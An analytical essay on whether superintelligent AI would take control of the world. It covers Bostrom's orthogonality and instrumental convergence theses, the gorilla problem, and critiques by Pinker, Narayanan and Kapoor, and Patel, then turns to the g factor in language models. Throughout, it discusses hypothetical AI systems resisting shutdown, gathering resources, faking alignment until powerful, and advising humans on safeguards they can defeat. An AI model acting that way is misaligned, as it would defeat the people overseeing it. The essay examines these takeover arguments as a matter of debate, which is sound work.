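Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will outperform humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. They think humans will probably remain better in some areas as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. They also mention limits in data and in how developers optimize these systems. They say AI struggles, for example, to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to do manual tasks.

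A different architecture is a good reason to expect a machine's profile of abilities to differ from ours, but a weaker reason to expect some of those abilities to stay below ours, because a machine's worst skill could still be better than our best. A simple calculation partly supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, though. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at any given task, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of winning all of them is about 82% for 20 tasks, 37% for 100 and almost zero for 2,000. But it would lose only about 20 of the 2,000 tasks, and most people would say it had outperformed us at "virtually all" of them. The argument from architecture makes it likely that humans will keep a few strengths, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would need us to keep many.

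The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different reason for doubt. In a debate from the time of GPT-3, an early language model, he compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. No single "superpower" produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and we build planes and X-ray machines separately. He also wondered who would pay to duplicate an entire human when a machine that only drives is so hard to build.

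The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that a sceptic in the 19th century could have made the same argument about computers, doubting that one device would ever play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each was hard, but one device now does them all. This shows that the variety of intellectual abilities is poor evidence that no single system will have them all, though it doesn't show that one will.

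### Whether danger requires it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Kelly by name in the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He agrees that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with that of Google's search engine. He also thinks a machine could exceed people in all the dimensions that matter, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell remarks that this doesn't help the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

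I think Russell is right that a lead in some abilities doesn't help if those abilities don't affect the outcome. If people remain better than machines at folding laundry or reading a friend's mood, that alone won't keep them in charge. The same can be true of a machine's lead. A machine that outdid us at two thousand things but couldn't keep its own power supply running would depend on people or other machines until it could. The danger therefore depends less on how many skills each side has than on which ones. We can't learn from Kelly's argument or the chimpanzee example which skills would decide a conflict between people and machines.

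### How to read a failure or a success

On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle shows only that it has a blind spot, and we should expect strong systems to have some. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. If all abilities lay on one scale, the classifier's mistake would put it far below us, because no human would make it.

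People who hold this view are equally cautious about AI's successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. When a person scores that well, we tend to assume they would be good at many other things too, because those abilities often go together in people. We can't assume they go together in a machine, so its high score is weak evidence about anything the test didn't cover.

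Single results are still useful. One clear failure at a task refutes the claim that a system beats people at everything on a list that includes that task. The failure also matters a great deal to anyone who planned to rely on the system for that task, however well it does elsewhere. Likewise, a system that becomes excellent at breaking into computers is a problem for their owners even if it can't count the letters in a word.

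## The view that machines more capable than people would take control

Skill at breaking into computers gives a machine the means to harm people, but not a reason to do it. Those who expect AI to take control supply the reason with an argument about goals. A machine's goal here is simply the outcome it acts to bring about, whether or not it feels any desire for it. The argument has four premises:

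1. Machines will exceed people in the abilities that matter for getting one's way.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Most goals give whoever has them reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped.
4. When two sides want incompatible things, the more capable side decides the outcome.

If all four are true, people stand to lose control of any machine whose goals conflict with theirs. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Russell made this point in a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted. He worries about machines that use more information and look further ahead than people can, and so are better at completing whatever objectives people give them. The trouble starts when the objective isn't quite what people wanted. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't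 eat.

### Turing, Good and the gorillas

In 1951, Turing forecast that machines would take control. He expected them to overtake us quickly because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, but he didn't explain why they would want anything that conflicted with our wishes. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

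In a 1959 lecture, I. J. Good said that handing our problems to ever better machines could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He later added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The weakness of this proviso is that only an already docile machine would give honest advice. One trying to escape could recommend a safeguard it knew how to defeat, and people less clever than the machine might not notice.

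Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the cleverest individual at every intellectual activity. To start designing better machines, a machine needs to surpass people only at that one activity. But even a machine that can outthink any one person may be unable to take control, because it would still face billions of people who can work together.

The best-known illustration of the argument compares humans with gorillas. The economist Campanella (2024) recounts that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the human line. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence.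 Russell later named this the gorilla problem. The Next Web reports that he asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

Like Russell's chimpanzee example, this version of the argument requires machines to be far ahead of people only in the abilities that bring power. It doesn't require malice, since people greatly harm gorillas just by clearing forest for farms and mines. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas had no influence over what early humans wanted, whereas people build AI and try to choose its goals.

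Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, argues more generally that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Babies are an exception, since they get their parents to do a great deal for them. But this works only because parents care about their babies, so even this exception depends on what the more intelligent side wants.

### A lead over everyone at once

To take over the world, an agent would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to let it achieve complete world domination. Outwitting one person, or even one government, isn't enough. What gives an agent such an advantage depends on the opposition, according to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence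 might gain such an advantage and could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the top.

Bostrom's version of this view requires a machine that could outcompete everyone else combined, including governments and companies with their tools and their own AI systems. A machine slightly better than each of its rivals couldn't count on beating all of them together. Its lead over the next-best AI therefore matters at least as much as its lead over people.

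Countries have had large leads before without taking over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* tells how a postwar plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote him on the Security Council. Bostrom argues that much of what restrains people in such a position wouldn't restrain an artificial system. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would help. A machine might value each additional paperclip as much as the last. If it had 100 paperclips, a gamble with a 51% chance of 200 and a 49% chance of none would leave it with 102 on average, so it would take the gamble.

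Destroying humanity could require less ability than ruling it. A machine might need only one narrow ability to kill everyone. For example, it could release a lethal virus without ever having dominated people, then break down because nobody was left to maintain it.

### Why a clever machine could have almost any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard form of the claim that machines' goals may differ from ours. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step toward something else. For example, a brilliant agent could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other,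 where almost every point stands for a possible agent.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't say whether he agrees, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and the thesis covers only that kind of skill. He treats morality the same way. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might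 plan superbly but lack whatever else full understanding requires.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build an AI with a goal such as calculating digits of pi than one with human values. That is less obvious now that developers train language models on human writing, although a system that can write well about human values may not act on them.

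### Why different goals could favour the same means

Bostrom uses a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to argue that even a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi could be dangerous. The thesis, which builds on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

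An agent has a reason to stay in existence, since it can usually do more for its goal if it is still around. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do it "if it's dead". An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, because a later version with a different goal would stop working toward the present one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help with most goals too.

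Even a machine with a modest goal can have a reason to gather resources. Suppose it has to make 32 paperclips and has made them, but might have miscounted. Bostrom notes that it could use extra resources to check. With invented numbers, say it starts with a 1% chance of error and each check halves that chance. The first check makes it half a percentage point more confident, the next a quarter of a point, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and gathering resources for more checks.

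Bostrom also gives cases where these reasons don't apply. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much. An agent that can get reliable advice from experts may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. One without the technology to turn raw materials into anything useful may not want more of them. Bostrom also concedes that we don't fully understand how other powerful agents would affect what an agent has reason to pursue. His case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a machine that is already very powerful, with advanced technology and no serious rivals.

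A weaker machine might produce more digits of pi by cooperating with people. But Bostrom warns that if this is its only reason to cooperate, it will destroy them as soon as it calculates that doing so would produce more digits. Good behaviour while a machine is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

Developers don't have to build machines that pursue a fixed goal in this way. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, and he expects this uncertainty to make them more deferential. If a machine thinks that people may know something about its objective that it doesn't, it has a reason to let them stop it.

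### From possible to likely

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. In *The Problem* (2024, since revised), it says that superintelligent AI is very likely to act on goals, and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. MIRI also thinks a sufficiently aggressive government response could prevent extinction.

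MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Including military capacity largely settles who would win a war, so the dispute moves to whether anyone will build such a system. The definition is also stricter than the argument requires, since a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would presumably be enough for machines to take control.

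Their book says that developers now grow AI models rather than writing them by hand, and don't understand how the models' abilities arise. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call the book's position speculative and reply that this opacity reflects the complexity of neural networks and doesn't prove that a model has a strategy of its own. They are right that a system can be both opaque and harmless. But opacity still matters, because developers who can't read a system's goals have trouble checking that they instilled the right ones. How often training produces dangerous goals is a separate, empirical question.

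People who take the argument seriously give very different probabilities. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%", assuming a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Losing control covers much more than extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's.

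Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks companies can't control even today's AI. He also fears that if they did learn to control superintelligences, the machines would obey only a handful of people, and everyone else would still have lost control.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument depends on using one word in two senses. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival.

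The philosophers Müller and Cannon believe that the two premises are true in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about a machine escaping human control refers to general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The premise that a machine could have any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal it has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

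If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that a machine that greatly exceeds us in virtually every domain could have just any goal. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone who grew up believing that life was about counting grains of sand could come to doubt it, and such a machine should be able to do the same.

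Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it has no information about the rest of the world and is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, a program like it would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that controlling more of the world would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to consider a wider context as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep reassessing what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

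Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual account, it could decide to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans because that would help it win, but it couldn't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its thinking should stop there, and say that the line seems arbitrary. They still accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly.

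### Whether a machine would rethink its goal

The most convincing reply comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but says it would still have to judge any alternative by that goal. If a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had.

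Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine, reads its goal and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the machine obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

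In discussing AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from believing it. A superintelligent machine can consider anything we can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it should be too intelligent to believe that. One statement on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, it has no negative utility for the machine, which will therefore reject the statement as false.

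Häggström's reply seems to answer the charge of ambiguity. A machine can consider more of its situation and find new ways to reach its goal without doubting the goal. The general in Müller and Cannon's example still wants to win the war when she gives up a battle. But the reply works only for an agent that has a stable final goal and judges everything else by it. Häggström admits that assuming such an agent involves some circularity, and he isn't sure that people have final goals. It isn't obvious that every highly capable AI will have one either.

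He also discusses a possibility that Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, pointed out to him. A superintelligence's goals might shift over time until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. In that case, its developers couldn't give it any lasting goal they wanted, but they could try to start it near a good stable point.

Häggström's reasoning would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, so he lets it reduce the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. He estimates that probability at roughly 10% for the next hundred years.

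Even a machine that discovered the true morality and acted on it might not spare us. Bostrom considered the possibility that this morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. If people could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way.

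## The view that superior intellect would not bring control

All of these scenarios depend on a machine far more intelligent than people trying to take control and succeeding. Some critics think it wouldn't try, because intelligence doesn't come with a wish to rule. Others think it would fail, because people will have AI of their own or because power depends mostly on things other than intelligence.

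### Where a wish to dominate comes from

Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that the fear of a robot takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. He compares it to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people, it came from natural selection, a competitive process that left us with urges to beat rivals and gather resources. Pinker says an engineered machine could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

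Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. They wrote that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They also pointed to Asian elephants, an intelligent species whose females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

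The elephants are decent evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but people who fear a takeover already accept this, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis shows. They reply that instrumental convergence could lead a machine to seek power without any such wish. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this reasoning with the paperclip machine, although they doubt it. By the same reasoning, even a shmoo could be dangerous, because if its only goal were to feed as many people as possible, it would have a reason to seize farmland and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

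In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two very different things. An evolved creature has drives that stay the same in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, whereas a digital system has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context. Boudry says that no AI system so far has drives of the evolved kind. If he is right, the paperclip reasoning doesn't apply to present systems, because it assumes a machine that pursues one outcome across many situations and looks far enough ahead to see that people might stop it.

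This is a better argument than the one about evolution, but it depends on how developers build AI, which can change. Customers want systems that finish long jobs and work around obstacles, and those are closer to the kind of AI the paperclip argument requires. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote in a newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, of "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The claim that machines have no evolutionary inheritance is also weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and win.

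Pinker also rejects stories in which a machine misreads its instructions, such as one that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories self-refuting because they assume that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains couldn't work out what people meant, even though working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

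Pinker's point about stupidity is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still aim at something else. His point about testing is more convincing, and Narayanan and Kapoor develop it. If a company sent a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

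Testing is less effective on a machine that behaves well only until it has enough power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception and add defences outside the system.

### People with AI tools

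Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument could hold even if machines did seek power. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their view, those who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about preventing this, and so focus on ensuring that an extremely powerful AI would be harmless.

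Narayanan and Kapoor begin their account of human ability with the fact that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They say we are already, in a sense, "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice when they restricted their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, which is one reason they can describe a superintelligence while Narayanan and Kapoor find the usual idea of one incoherent.

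Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on the moves it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

In many other fields, they think, people already perform close to the limit because the remaining errors are due to chance. Suppose, for example, that in each of a thousand elections, the best available information gives the favourite a 60% chance of winning. Even a perfect forecaster would expect to call only 600 correctly. If a trained team expects to get 580, a superintelligence with the same information could expect to get at most 20 more.

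Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so human brains have probably not reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their prediction was not about brains, since better polls, training and software also improve people's forecasts, and better AI can too.

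This reply makes the claim easier to defend but less reassuring. Someone with access to an AI can usually match it by copying its answers, as in chess, but may then be adding nothing. To stay in control, people also have to notice when the AI is wrong or is working against them. That is hardest when the AI they rely on has goals that conflict with theirs, as the takeover argument assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler and more reliable AI systems could oversee the stronger ones, but this would help only if the simpler systems could recognise what the stronger ones were doing.

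### The slow spread of technology

Even a very capable system has little effect until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up clearly in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

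Safety also slows the development and use of AI. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing relied partly on doctors' diagnoses. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that limits like these lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

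These examples are good evidence about how organisations adopt technology but much weaker evidence about a takeover. A machine that could break into computers wouldn't have to wait for their owners to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about human criminals in a May 2026 essay, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their original essay also leaves out military AI, a serious omission here because an army at war might quickly give machines dangerous powers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

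Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have kept their position in 2026, though they have clarified it. In May the journalist Derek Thompson praised their 2025 essay, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" They answered that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, while their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays up to August 2026, still presents the 2025 essay as foundational. They had already conceded in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones.

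### Authority, trust and cooperation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) admits that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

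Patel's definition closely resembles Legg and Hutter's. Theirs partly avoids the problem because it measures how an agent would do across many environments, while Stalin's power shows only how he did in one. But the story points to a weakness in the claim that the more capable side decides the outcome. The claim is nearly true by definition if "capable" means good at getting one's way, but a machine's skill at mathematics doesn't show that it is capable in that sense. If "capable" means good at abstract reasoning, the claim could easily be false, since, as Patel says, physicists aren't running the world.

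Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong idea about power because they were designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who treat AGI as something that will simply dissolve human institutions.

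Pinker wrote in 2018 that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip to run on. The AI would still have to get the chip made, which takes a factory, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world.

Patel says developers are now making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that this kind of ability isn't strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. Developers could also change how they train AI. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as particularly important abilities in an AI that might not reliably follow human intentions. In NDTV's *Superintelligent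 AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026), he says these abilities will improve if AI systems are given tasks like running a company.

A commenter on Patel's essay at the Effective Altruism Forum gives a different reply. People have to combine their talents to achieve anything large, so power goes to whoever can direct the group. An AI could instead run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals. Each copy might understand physics as well as a great physicist and people as well as Trump does. The commenter thinks such a group could get its way by means humans would struggle to prevent or even detect.

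Patel's own example gives this reply some support. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, so his ingenuity didn't make him powerful. But Patel says having many people like Trevithick helped Britain set up a global empire. Thousands of copies of a brilliant machine might likewise achieve what one copy couldn't.

But British inventors lived in a country that already had ships, money and a government. The copies would need someone else's computers, and cooperating well with one another wouldn't make people trust or obey them. They would have to earn what they needed, get it by persuasion or deceit, or steal it. The commenter concedes part of this by saying machines will gain control of the physical world only if they get the opportunity.

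Ordinary business might provide that opportunity. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. If he is right, a sudden takeover by one brilliant machine is less likely, but humans could still lose control gradually.

### What would count against each objection

The takeover argument depends on all four of its premises, so a successful objection to any one would defeat it. Pinker and LeCun in effect deny the third premise, that most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Evidence against them would be a system with an ordinary task, and no instruction to protect itself, that kept acquiring extra computers or blocking attempts to switch it off because this helped with the task. A system that did so only when researchers asked it to play a villain would be much weaker evidence.

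Narayanan and Kapoor deny the first premise, arguing that machines will not exceed people who also have AI in the abilities that matter. Their position would be hard to defend if AI clearly beat well-equipped teams of trained forecasters, or proved much better than trained people at persuading others to harm their own interests. The persuasion test would need real stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in one existing study had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. Their forecast of slow adoption would be wrong if hospitals, banks and governments handed important decisions to new AI systems within a year or two, without the usual testing.

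Patel denies the fourth premise, that the more capable side decides the outcome. The clearest evidence against him would be an AI that started with no money or authority and gained both while people who had plenty of each tried to stop it. An AI that a company's board put in charge wouldn't count, because people would have given it that authority, but the board might still find it hard to take the authority back.

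## Is there one general ability, in people or in machines?

Patel thinks AI can become excellent at coding without becoming much better at gaining power. But if every mental skill depended on one general ability, a machine that got far better at programming would also get better at persuading people. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have such an ability, and researchers have recently begun to apply psychologists' methods to language models.

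### What g is

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at spotting patterns in shapes. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, helps with all mental tests.

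Researchers estimate g with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many tests. In a closely related method, principal component analysis, they give each test a weight and add up each person's weighted scores. They choose the weights so that this total, the first component, captures as much as possible of the differences between people. A second component does the same for the remaining differences.

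Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical figure of 40–60% for real human data. Different sets of tests give nearly identical estimates of g, and those estimates predict school results and job performance. But about half of the variation is unrelated to g, so people can be good at one thing and poor at another.

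The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken a statistical summary for a real thing in the head. He argued that researchers can describe the same correlations equally well with several factors of similar size, such as verbal and spatial ability, and no dominant one. He was right about the mathematics, but those factors usually correlate with one another too, so a general factor tends to reappear when researchers analyse those correlations.

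Even a strong general factor doesn't have to come from a single ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities that matter equally, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 64% of the variation, more than in typical human data, even though there is no general ability. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. There is very good evidence for the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

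In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several fairly independent intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, and that ordinary tests mostly measure language and logic. This limits what Spearman's correlations show, though it doesn't refute them. Tests that leave out dancing and tact can't show whether g helps with either.

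### Why IQ has no meaning for a superintelligence

An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, set the average at 100 and adjust the scores so that 15 points equal one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people.

It makes no sense to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. Equal differences in IQ need not be equal differences in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measuring AI, notes that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

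IQ scores rank people against each other, so they lose their meaning far above the human range. If scores kept following the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher, and only about 8 billion people are alive. An IQ of 1,000 would require comparison with a population that doesn't exist. If a machine answered every question on an IQ test correctly, that would show only that the test was too easy for it.

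### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for something like g in machines by treating each language model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023) did this with 591 models and 12 tests, and found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They preferred to call this factor general achievement, because they saw little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

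Newer studies have found a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% to the first component but finds up to three components larger than random data would produce. Krakauer's figure of 90% is the highest, but it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and he calls his results provisional.

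Krakauer's second component accounts for about 7%. It separates school-level arithmetic and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. After he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities under the general one. The method probably produces much of this negative correlation. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that looks strong on one benchmark must look weak on others. With five benchmarks of similar spread, this alone would make the average remaining correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The way the benchmarks pair up could still reflect real specialisation, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

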